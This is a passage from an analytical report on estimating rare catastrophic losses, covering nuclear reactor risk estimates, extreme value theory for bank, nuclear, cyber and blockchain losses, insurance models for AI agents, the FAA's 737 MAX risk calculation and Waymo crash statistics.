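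Precursor analysis corrects some of these omissions, because analysts can extend a model after an unexpected event. But an accident sequence adds nothing to the sum if no part of it has occurred yet. Making models bigger does not solve the problem either. Nobody can prove that the risk model for Leibstadt lists every accident sequence, even though it has 21,730 basic events and more than 10,000 pages of documentation.

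In *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021) instead built simpler models that analysts can apply to many plants. They included a type of common-cause failure that most models omit, in which a problem such as a bad procedure or a poor safety culture disables several different safety systems. They assumed that 0.02% to 2% of a system's failures are of this type. For a system that fails once in 10,000 calls, the probability of such a failure is therefore 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per call.

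Two fully independent systems of that reliability would fail together once in 100 million calls (10⁻⁸). The probabilities in Ayoub and colleagues' range are also small, but they are 2 to 200 times as high. A model that leaves out dependent failures can therefore be badly wrong about sequences in which several systems have to fail.

### The early estimates against later experience

The early estimates are now old enough to compare with what happened. Wheatley and colleagues count 3,440 US reactor-years from 1980 to about the time of their study. Adding about 95 reactor-years for each year since then gives a total of roughly 4,100 by the end of 2025. No US commercial reactor had a core damage accident in that time. The table shows how many accidents each estimate implies, assuming a constant rate.

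| Estimate | Rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 study, upper figure | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 18 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1982 study, lower figure | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 7 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average of plant risk assessments by 1983 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 | 29% |
| Final estimate for 1980–81 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 | 52% |
| INPO's claim, a thirtieth of the 1982 upper figure | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 | 54% |
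| WASH-1400, 1975 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 81% |

The 1982 rate clearly does not describe the years since 1980. INPO's claim that the study's estimate was thirty times too high fits the record, but INPO apparently left out Three Mile Island when it calculated that factor. With the accident included, INPO's figures gave 7.6 × 10⁻⁴, which implies about three accidents since 1980 and a 4% chance of none. The estimate for 1980–81 fits the record well, but an estimate ten times lower would fit too.

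The 1982 study may still have been right about the 1970s. Purple expected the changes already ordered to remove about 85% of the estimated risk, which would leave 2.6 to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one to three expected accidents since 1980. The chance of having none would be 6% to 35%, so the original estimate is compatible with the absence of accidents since 1980 if the changes worked as well as the NRC expected.

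The record is equally consistent with the opposite explanation, that the repairs achieved nothing and the 1982 study overestimated the rate. By the rule of three, 4,100 reactor-years without an accident rule out only rates above about 7 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The lower 1982 figure is a little over twice that bound and the upper one about six times, so an overestimate by those factors would be enough to explain the record. Double counting could account for a good part of it. The clean record limits the rate after 1980, but that rate depends on both the original risk and the effect of the repairs, and we cannot separate the two from the record alone.

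Later precursors have lower scores, which could reflect the repairs, but some of the apparent improvement could also come from analysts giving operators more credit for recovery. The scores of the nine significant precursors since 1984 add up to only 0.035, whereas those of the 1970s precursors other than Three Mile Island add up to 0.94 over about a tenth of the operating time. But the scoring changed as well. INPO gave the Browns Ferry fire 0.0036, which would be unremarkable on the later list, whereas the 1982 study gave it 0.39.

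Scoring old and new events by the same method would help. The Oak Ridge team tried this in its 1984 report and got accident frequencies of 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year for 1969–79 and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for 1980–81, a fourteenfold drop. However, one accident in 432 reactor-years is also 2.3 × 10⁻³, so the drop may reflect little more than Three Mile Island having happened in the first period.

Counts of individual failures are better evidence, because they depend much less on how analysts score whole events. The 1984 report compared the number of failures of each safety function in 1980–81 with the number that earlier experience predicted. At pressurised-water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, almost every count was lower than expected. No single difference was large enough to be convincing, but the Oak Ridge team took the consistent pattern as a sign of real improvement. Boiling-water reactors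 showed no such pattern. An inflated estimate of core damage would not explain why equipment failed less often, so at least some of the fall at pressurised-water reactors was probably real. It is still unknown how much of the gap between the 1982 estimate and later experience this improvement explains.

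## Estimating rare large losses from smaller ones, 1975–2026

The reactor estimates all depended on a model of how barriers fail. Banks and insurers often have no such model, but they have records of thousands of losses, most of them small. Since the mid-1970s they have been able to use such records to estimate how often much larger losses will happen.

The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a dataset. It needs only the sizes of the losses and the period in which they happened, not their causes. Road-safety researchers use it too, with near-collisions in place of losses.

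### The generalised Pareto distribution

The analyst chooses a high threshold u, discards every loss below it and measures how far the remaining losses exceed it. For nearly all the distributions that statisticians use, these excesses follow approximately the same family of curves if the threshold is high enough. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, credit the theorem to Balkema and de Haan, who published it in 1974, and to Pickands, who published it in 1975. The curves are called generalised Pareto distributions. Among losses above u, the share that exceed it by more than y is

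(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ is an amount of money and sets the typical size of an excess. The shape parameter ξ sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. If ξ is negative, no loss can exceed the threshold by more than σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and very large losses are practically impossible. If ξ is positive, each tenfold increase in size makes very large losses rarer by a factor of about 10^(1/ξ), which is 100 when ξ is 0.5 and 10 when ξ is 1.

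The average excess is σ/(1 − ξ), which grows without limit as ξ approaches 1. The variance becomes infinite at ξ = 0.5. Once ξ reaches 1, the average of past losses never settles, because occasionally a new loss outweighs most of the earlier ones.

The theorem guarantees that the error in each probability is small above a high enough threshold, but even a small error can be larger than the probability of a catastrophe. An error of one in 10,000, for example, is 25 times a true probability of one in 250,000.

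### A worked example

Suppose an industry has ten losses a year above $10 million, and σ is also $10 million. A loss of $10 billion exceeds the threshold by $9,990 million, so y/σ is 999. If ξ is 0.5, the share of these losses that reach $10 billion is (1 + 499.5)^(−2), or about 1 in 250,000. At ten losses a year, a loss that large happens about once every 25,000 years. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ξ.

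| ξ | Median loss | Average loss | Losses above $100 million in ten years | Average time between losses above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $17 million | $20 million | 0.01 | practically never |
| 0.5 | $18 million | $30 million | 3.3 | 25,000 years |
| 0.8 | $19 million | $60 million | 7.2 | 430 years |
| 1.0 | $20 million | infinite | 10 | 100 years |

The median loss hardly changes from row to row. As ξ rises from 0.5 to 1, losses above $100 million become three times as frequent, and losses above $10 billion become 250 times as frequent. A modest error in ξ, which might go unnoticed in the data, therefore greatly changes the estimated frequency of catastrophes.

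Errors of that size are normal. With n losses above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n. Ten years of records in this industry would give 100 losses, so an estimate of 0.8 would have a standard error of 0.18 and a 95% range of about 0.45 to 1.15. With σ fixed at $10 million, that range implies a loss above $10 billion anywhere from once in 46 years to once in 79,000 years. Analysts usually estimate σ from the same losses, and the highest and lowest frequencies then still differ by a factor of about a thousand. Narrowing the range for ξ to ±0.1 would take about 1,250 losses, or 125 years of records, and the industry is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

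### Choosing the threshold

That calculation assumes the analyst has already found the right threshold. A threshold set too low includes losses that do not fit the curve, which biases the estimate, while one set too high leaves too few losses to estimate ξ precisely. Murphy and Tawn (2023) describe this trade-off in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*. Their method chooses a threshold automatically and includes the uncertainty of that choice in the final result. Belzile and Davison (2026), who review more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, say that many analysts do not do this.

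If the curve fits above $10 million, it also fits above any higher threshold, where ξ stays the same and only σ changes. As one check, the analyst can therefore raise the threshold step by step and see whether the estimate of ξ levels off.

Hill's method is a common way of estimating heavy tails. The analyst takes the largest losses, divides each by the smallest of them and averages the natural logarithms of the results. For losses of $80, $40, $20 and $10 million, the average is 1.04, which is the estimate of ξ. The analyst then repeats the calculation with more or fewer losses and looks for a range in which the estimate barely changes, though some datasets have no such range. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, Chen and Wang show a stable range that starts near the top 5% of the data and gives a ξ of about 1.2.

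Many papers report the tail index α, which is 1/ξ, so a low α means a heavy tail.

### Bank operational losses

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, defines operational risk as a bank's risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events (quoted in Cirillo and Taleb, 2017). This includes fraud and computer failures. Under one standard approach, a bank measures this risk by the 99.9% quantile of its losses (Horbenko and Ruckdeschel, 2010, *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*). For annual losses, that is the amount they would exceed in one year out of 1,000.

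No bank has 1,000 years of records, so banks have to extrapolate. In the invented industry, a single loss that happens once in 1,000 years is about $2 billion if ξ is 0.5, $20 billion if it is 0.8 and $100 billion if it is 1.

The best-known estimates are in Moscadelli's *The modelling of operational risk* (2004). Moscadelli, who worked in banking supervision at the Bank of Italy, had more than 47,000 observations from 89 banks, according to *Bank of Italy official posts op risk paper*. Chen and Wang report his results for eight lines of business as tail indices of 0.7 to 1.2, or ξ from about 0.8 to 1.4. ξ was above 1 in six of the eight, so their fitted curves had no finite mean, but it was significantly above 1 in only two. In *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan studied individual banks and also found that Pareto-type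 curves suited most types of loss.

A ξ above 1 reverses the usual benefit of spreading risk. Two independent lines of business normally need less than twice the capital of one, because they rarely have their worst years together. With a ξ of 1.4, the extreme quantile for the pair is about 2.6 times that for one line. Having two lines doubles the chance of a very large loss, and the other line's reserves barely help to cover it.

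### The cost of nuclear accidents

The method can estimate the risk of nuclear accidents without relying on event trees. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 at nuclear plants and elsewhere in the fuel cycle. They estimated the total cost of each in 2013 dollars, counting every death as $6 million. For the 59 accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, they found a tail index of about 0.55, or a ξ of about 1.8. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage in the record.

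The distribution of nuclear accident costs changed after Three Mile Island. The median cost of accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail became much heavier. An analyst in 1980 who fitted a distribution to the earlier accidents would probably have greatly underestimated the chance of a loss on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima.

Wheatley and colleagues argue that the largest accidents are bigger than even the heavy-tailed curve predicts. They call these events "dragon-kings" and suggest that past a certain point an accident becomes uncontrollable because one failure sets off others. If so, extrapolating from smaller accidents underestimates the largest ones.

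Their evidence is stronger for radiation than for cost. Of 15 large radiation releases, four are well above the line that fits the rest: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. A model that puts the largest releases in a separate group fits significantly better (p = 0.04), but this evidence is thin because there are only 15 releases and the researchers picked out the four from a graph before testing them. For cost, tests of the three most expensive accidents gave p-values of about 0.1, short of the usual standard for significance. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) examined the same kind of data and concluded that the largest accidents are dragon-kings, though it notes that the shape of the data weakens the tests.

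Wheatley and colleagues used a heavier tail for the costliest accidents and estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and a 50% chance of one as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. They warned that these figures were extremely uncertain. No accident as costly as Three Mile Island occurred in those ten years, but this is little evidence for or against a forecast that gave it an even chance.

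### Cyber catastrophes

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to estimate cyber disasters far larger than any in recent years. An earlier dataset contained only six large disasters from the past decade, too few to fit a curve, so the researchers used a language model to find ordinary insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that shared a cause. They found more than 150 events, each affecting at least two organisations. When they checked 300 of the grouped claims by hand, four were wrong.

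Insurance claims do not show the full economic loss, so the study measures the size of an event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims each year. A tenfold increase in size made events about 5.5 times rarer. That implies a tail index of 0.74 and a ξ of about 1.35, so the fitted curve has no finite mean. (The study reports an exponent of 1.74, which describes the density and is one higher than the tail index.)

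The largest event was the 2023 attack on users of the file-transfer software MOVEit. Henderson and colleagues assume a loss of $2 billion for an event of that size and extend the curve to larger ones.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Implied loss | Average time between events | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years |
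| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years |

The times are averages over 10,000 resampled versions of the data, and averaging times makes large events look rarer than averaging frequencies does. Suppose half the samples gave 50 years and half gave 350. The average time would be 200 years, but the average frequency would be about once in 88 years. Applying the factor of 5.5 twice to the four-year figure gives about 130 years for a $200 billion event, instead of 206.

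The historical record is also worse than the curve predicts. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the curve predicts about one event at least ten times as large in the 28 years from 1998, but the record includes nine. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the historical losses occurred by 2004, and that only one event since 2005 was ten times as large as the $1.7 billion CrowdStrike failure of 2024, in which a faulty software update disrupted many organisations at once. Their estimate may therefore suit current conditions, but only if the risks of 1998–2004 do not return.

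The fit is acceptable, with a p-value of 0.524 in a test where anything above 0.1 counts as plausible. Two curves with thinner tails fitted slightly better, but not significantly. The study used the heavier-tailed curve to get a worst case. About 150 events are too few to determine which curve is right, and the choice greatly affects estimates for events 100 times the size of the largest one.

Henderson and colleagues conclude that insurers could cope with a $200 billion cyber loss, since five natural disasters in the past 20 years have cost more than $100 billion each. They also think the true risk may be lower, because people react to an attack while it is spreading. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, for example, companies not yet infected switched off their computers.

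### Automated financial protocols

A financial protocol is a program on a blockchain that lends, trades or stores money by fixed rules, without anyone approving each transaction. These programs are narrow automated systems, and they have lost money often enough for statistical analysis. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and focused on 601 technical exploits that someone could in theory have stopped with an emergency mechanism, such as freezing an account or pausing the program. These exploits cost $9.6 billion, and fewer than 50 of them caused about 80% of the losses.

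The study reports that the losses follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.33. Elem and Talmon take the result of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as confirmation. The test measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted shares of losses below each size, which here was 0.150, or 15 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.001.

In the standard form of this test, the p-value is the chance of seeing a gap between the data and the fitted curve at least as large as the one observed, if the data came from that curve. A value below 0.001 is therefore strong evidence against the power law rather than for it. The cyber study treated a high p-value as support for the curve. A small p-value would support a heavy tail only if the test had compared the losses with a thinner-tailed alternative, and the study describes no such comparison.

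It is also unclear whether 1.33 is the tail index or, as in the cyber study, one more than the tail index. Neither reading fits the reported concentration of losses well. With a tail index of 1.33, the largest 50 of 601 losses would make up roughly 54% of the total, well below the reported 80%. With an index of 0.33, a single loss would usually make up most of the total.

The losses are unequal enough to support the study's practical advice to prepare for the largest exploits, but this doesn't justify extrapolating to losses larger than any yet seen. Because the study is about emergency stops, it reasonably leaves out ten collapses that a stop could not have prevented, including those of the Terra/Luna currencies and the exchange FTX. Those ten account for $61.8 billion, or 78% of all the losses in the dataset. Estimating the worst possible loss from the exploits alone would therefore miss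 the kind of event that caused most of the losses.

### The case for extrapolating, and its limits

Analysts use the method despite these problems because the alternatives also have serious weaknesses. An event tree leaves out sequences nobody has imagined, while a record of losses includes any unexpected ones that have happened. Wheatley and colleagues say that almost all statistical studies of past nuclear accidents have found that risk models underestimated the danger. Specialists in those models reply that many models cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant, so the two kinds of estimate do not measure quite the same thing. An insurer that refuses to extrapolate still has to set a price, and may in effect assume that no future loss can exceed the worst so far.

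One objection is that no real loss can be infinite. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) gives the example of German floods between 1980 and 2013. The smaller annual losses follow a Pareto curve, but the 15 largest fall below it, and a curve with an upper limit puts the maximum annual loss at about 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. Insurers may also inspect the largest claims more closely, which makes the tail thinner than medium-sized claims suggest.

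An upper limit on losses helps only if its value is known. Wheatley and colleagues calculated the average yearly cost of nuclear accidents under different assumed maximums. The average is about $1.5 billion if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the worst case costs ten times as much. They found no sign of an upper limit in their data and noted that an accident near New York or Zurich could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

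Chen and Wang defend curves with infinite means for a similar reason. They agree that the world's money is finite, but say that such curves often fit the data better and that adding a limit can give varying or misleading results. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be certain any real dataset comes from a distribution with an infinite mean. For marine liability insurance, Albrecher and Beirlant report estimates of ξ between 0.8 and 1.1, so it is unclear whether the mean is finite.

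A second objection is that the largest losses may have different causes from the rest, as the financial collapses did. Extreme value theory replaces Heinrich's fixed ratio with a curve fitted to data, but it still assumes that the largest losses have the same causes as moderately large ones. A curve fitted to losses from exploits gives no information about the risk of a run on a currency, just as a count of slips in a warehouse gives none about the risk of forklift accidents.

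Incomplete records cause further errors. Garzon Rozo, Crook and Moreira point out in *Modelling Operational Risk using Extreme Value and Skew t copulas* (2017) that banks' loss databases usually leave out losses below a minimum amount. This does little harm if the threshold is above that minimum. But if some losses just above the threshold are also missing, large losses make up too much of the record and the tail looks heavier than it is. Unsettled claims can make the tail look lighter. Albrecher and Beirlant note that liability and catastrophe claims can take decades to settle, and until then the amount paid may understate the final cost.

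The method also ignores how close an event came to being worse. A near miss that cost nothing would not appear in a loss record. The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse would be recorded only as the cost of repairs and lost electricity, although the NRC considered it one of the most serious precursors in decades.

### Insurance and risk models for AI, 2025–2026

AI systems have produced too few insurance claims to estimate the tail of the loss distribution reliably, so most proposals from 2025 and 2026 assume a tail or use invented scenarios.

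In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) set out a plan by insurers and AI researchers for insuring AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. They expect conventional claims models to lag behind the technology because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. They also see signs that the tail of the loss distribution is getting heavier. The worst incidents have gone from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025, and three companies supply the AI models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect many customers.

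The concentration of suppliers is good evidence that losses could be correlated. The worsening incidents are weaker evidence of a heavier tail, since the worst loss on record tends to grow as more people use a technology, even if the distribution of losses stays the same. Trout and colleagues want specialists to write catastrophe scenarios and estimate the cost of each, rather than fit a distribution to the losses. They suggest using agents' test results in place of a claims history to set ordinary premiums. For the largest risks, they propose catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, and government support.

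*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes how scenario-writing could work, with one group inventing detailed catastrophes and a separate group of underwriters estimating their probability and cost. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Scenario-writing is meant to avoid the main weakness of a fitted tail, which is that it infers future risks only from past ones. But the probabilities come from the underwriters' judgement, and the paper's mathematical model of how losses arise is also an assumption.

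Other proposals give the tail a definite shape. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) considers a warehouse where AI-driven robots replace an older kind of automation. He starts with failure data from the older machines and adds a small probability of an extreme failure, whose size follows a generalised Pareto distribution. Banks use the same formula, but here experts assume the tail by choosing both the probability and ξ, which analysts can revise as data arrive. In the invented industry, choosing a ξ of 0.8 instead of 0.5 would make the estimated frequency of a $10 billion loss about 60 times as high.

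*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) has users enter a minimum, most likely and maximum value for each kind of loss, then simulates the total for a year. In one example, involving corrupted training data and a biased ranking system, fines and judgments cost at most $14,000 at a time, and the average annual loss is $55,884. The method may be adequate for budgeting, but it cannot show how likely a catastrophe is, because the user has already set the largest possible loss.

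Researchers can fit a tail when a system can generate its own data. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) estimates the worst losses of a system that learns by trial and error. It fits a generalised Pareto curve to the largest losses that the system's current strategy produces. The fitted tail describes only situations that arise in the training environment.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, price individual tasks from logs of what an agent did. Their loss amounts come from scenarios and 31 public cases, because no history of settled claims exists. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels in an audit, but Xu and colleagues say this does not confirm the size of the losses. They limit the method to agents with a defined role and fixed permissions, since only those produce comparable records. On this argument, ordinary losses from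 narrow systems should be easier to price than those from general-purpose agents.

A narrow role does not protect an insurer from a fault that all its customers share, such as a bad model update. Xu and colleagues show that selling more policies does not remove this risk. If each customer loses $1,000 on average in a normal year and $101,000 in a year with a shared fault, which happens 1% of the time, the expected loss is $2,000 per customer. The standard deviation of the insurer's average loss per customer stays at about $10,000 or more, five times the expected loss, however many customers it has. The 1% is again an assumption, and a few years of claims without a shared fault would do little to test it.

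## Automated flight controls and driverless cars, 2016–2026

Insurers of AI agents have too few claims to estimate how often large losses happen. Airliners and driverless cars are better documented, because airlines log their flights and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage. About three months before the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US regulator also calculated how often a fault in one of the airliner's automated systems would cause a crash.

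### The automatic trim system on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tend to push its nose up when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

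*The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a hearing record from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reproduces Boeing slides on the effects of a false sensor reading. Each time MCAS activated, it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, which takes about nine seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after they stopped if the sensor still read high. To end the cycle, pilots had to recognise the problem and cut off the automatic trim with separate switches.

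MCAS used only one sensor per flight, so a single faulty sensor could start an accident sequence, and the crew was the main barrier to a crash. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not considered MCAS malfunctions serious enough to require its more rigorous analysis. Boeing had also wrongly assumed that crews would respond correctly within three seconds.

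Boeing had some evidence against that assumption. In late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, found the test mentioned in at least six internal Boeing documents. Boeing could find no record of telling the FAA about it. One test cannot give a failure rate, but this one was direct evidence about pilot response, the most important barrier.

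### One recovery and two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. AirInsight reports that the captain switched off the automatic trim and the aircraft landed safely. Satcom Guru's *Regulations around augmentation systems* (2019) adds that the crew recognised the problem as runaway trim only after a pilot observing the flight suggested it.

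The next morning, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. Fortune (2018) describes the failures on the two flights as identical. MCAS activated 26 times on the second flight, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because the FAA had let Boeing leave it out of the crew manual.

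The Denpasar flight was a near miss by any definition. The ARMS scheme that some airlines use would probably give it the highest score, 2,500, because the crew had help from someone who is not normally in the cockpit. A reactor analyst would need to know what share of ordinary two-pilot crews would have failed to recover, and nobody had measured that. A better score would not have helped much, because there was only one night between the flights. Keeping the aircraft on the ground until someone had found the cause might have helped.

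On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to handle runaway trim but did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, and the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March.

The MAX entered service in May 2017 and flew for 17 months without a fatal crash. By the time regulators grounded it, it had had roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights, according to industry estimates in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, which implies about a million flights in total. The crash-free period therefore covered fewer than a million flights. By the rule of three, that record could not rule out a rate of three per million, so it was compatible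 with the accident rate the aircraft turned out to have.

### The FAA's calculation of December 2018

The FAA completed its risk analysis on 3 December 2018, between the two crashes. FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* sets out the method, which has the same structure as the reactor calculations:

expected accidents = faults per flight hour × flight hours × share of faults that end in an accident

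Multiplying the expected number of accidents by the number of deaths per accident gives the expected deaths. For the 737 MAX, the FAA assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation, even after the emergency directive, and applied this rate to a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives an estimate of 15.4 crashes without a fix, and the FAA's worksheet shows 2,920.9 deaths.

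The fault rate follows approximately from these figures. If 1 fault in 100 ends in a crash, 15.4 crashes require 1,540 faults. If all 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years, the fleet accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, so the FAA must have expected about one fault every 94 aircraft-years. Assuming each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, that is one fault in about 280,000 flight hours.

This reconstruction could be off by a moderate factor. Aircraft join and leave a fleet at different times, so the true exposure was probably smaller and the fault rate higher. But Gizmodo Australia gives the fleet's life as 30 to 45 years, and a longer life would lower the rate. The figure of about 190 deaths per crash is easier to check. It consists of about 181 passengers and crew, plus the FAA's allowance of 5 people on the ground for every 100 on board.

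The Columbian reports that the FAA's threshold for ordering a correction was 0.02, so the estimate of 15.4 was 770 times the threshold. But the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), an expert review that followed the crashes, reports that the FAA had no equivalent threshold for grounding an aircraft. The review describes this as appropriate because the decision belongs to the head of the agency.

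The case for letting the MAX fly was that nearly all of the 15 predicted crashes were far in the future, and the FAA expected Boeing to fix MCAS by July 2019. Boeing's worksheet assumed that the fleet would reach 560 aircraft before the fix. If the fleet grew steadily to that size from about 280 in early December, it would accumulate about 240 aircraft-years by July and have two or three faults. If 1 crew in 100 failed to handle such a fault, the chance of a crash by then was between 2% and 3%. That is a high risk to accept when a crash would kill about 190 people, but it was low enough that a software fix within seven months could seem adequate.

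### The assumption about pilots

That argument depends almost entirely on the figure of 1 in 100. The table shows what happens if that figure changes and the fault rate stays the same.

| Share of crews who fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Average time between crashes with 387 aircraft | Chance of a crash from 29 October 2018 to 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 24 years | 1% |
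| 1 in 10 | 154 | 2.4 years | 11% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 6 months | 45% |

The last column covers the 132 days between the two crashes, when the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387. The fleet accumulated about 113 aircraft-years in that time, which implies 1.2 expected faults at the FAA's fault rate. At least one occurred, so that rate may well have been about right.

The assumed crew failure rate of 1 in 100 was probably much too low. At that rate, the Ethiopian crew, the first known to have met the fault after the directive, had a 99% chance of recovering, but they crashed. A failure rate of one half would have made the crash 50 times as likely. A single case cannot give a precise rate, and at 95% confidence this one is compatible with any rate above about 2.5%. Other crews might also have recovered from the fault without anyone hearing about it, although that seems unlikely so soon after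 Lion Air.

Like the operator at the invented water-treatment plant with the shared sensor, the crew was not an independent barrier. The false reading that activated MCAS also made it harder for the crew to stop what followed. It could set off a stall warning that shook the control column, make the controls heavier and trigger a message that the airspeed readings disagreed.

The movement was also hard to interpret. Satcom Guru points out that another system on the 737 routinely trims the aircraft automatically, which could hide what MCAS was doing. A crew that handles runaway trim well in a simulator session devoted to it may do much worse when several alarms go off together and none indicates the cause.

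Boeing's design for MCAS relied on the crew as a safeguard. In November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a single fault could not make MCAS fail, because a trained pilot was there to back it up. The FAA's safety chief, Ali Bahrami, later gave a similar defence at a hearing of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In written answers after the hearing, however, the FAA conceded that the industry's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond had not allowed for the full range of pilot experience worldwide.

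An uncertainty range would have revealed this problem. The National Academies found that the FAA's method did not adequately describe the uncertainty in its inputs, and warned that this could mislead decision-makers. For the MAX, a range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 for crew failure would have put the estimated chance of a crash before July 2019 between under 3% and over 70%. The upper figure would have been clearly unacceptable, and a few dozen simulator sessions with ordinary airline crews would have narrowed the range considerably.

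How much influence the calculation had is unclear. The committee could not establish which of the FAA's senior leaders knew of it, and Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details. The FAA replied that the method was only one of its tools, and that it had issued the directive and required a redesign before the analysis was finished. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis was consistent with the FAA's, but this adds little support for either analysis if both relied on the same assumption about how pilots would respond.

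### Driverless miles and the number of deaths

Driverless cars have no pilot to take over, and people have tried to judge their safety mainly by mileage. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the more exact version of the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Measuring that same rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires data on nearly a hundred deaths.

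In 2016 these distances seemed out of reach. RAND calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven about 220.6 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It now adds more than 4 million miles a week, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). At that rate, the total would have passed 275 million around the beginning of July.

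Mileage alone is not enough to establish the cars' safety, because RAND's shorter distance applies only if nobody dies. Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes, though they were not necessarily at fault. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. An analyst could reasonably exclude such a death, but would then have to exclude similar deaths from the figures for human drivers too.

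At the national rate RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.4 deaths in 220.6 million miles, and a 9% chance of none. Even a record with no deaths would not quite have met the usual standard of evidence. A record with two deaths would be compatible with a rate between 0.1 and 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate. City streets differ from the national road network, so the national rate is only a rough standard for these cars.

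The results for less severe crashes are much stronger. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The reductions in the table come from Waymo (2026), and the last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
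| Serious injury or death | 94% | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 306 | 373 | 67 |
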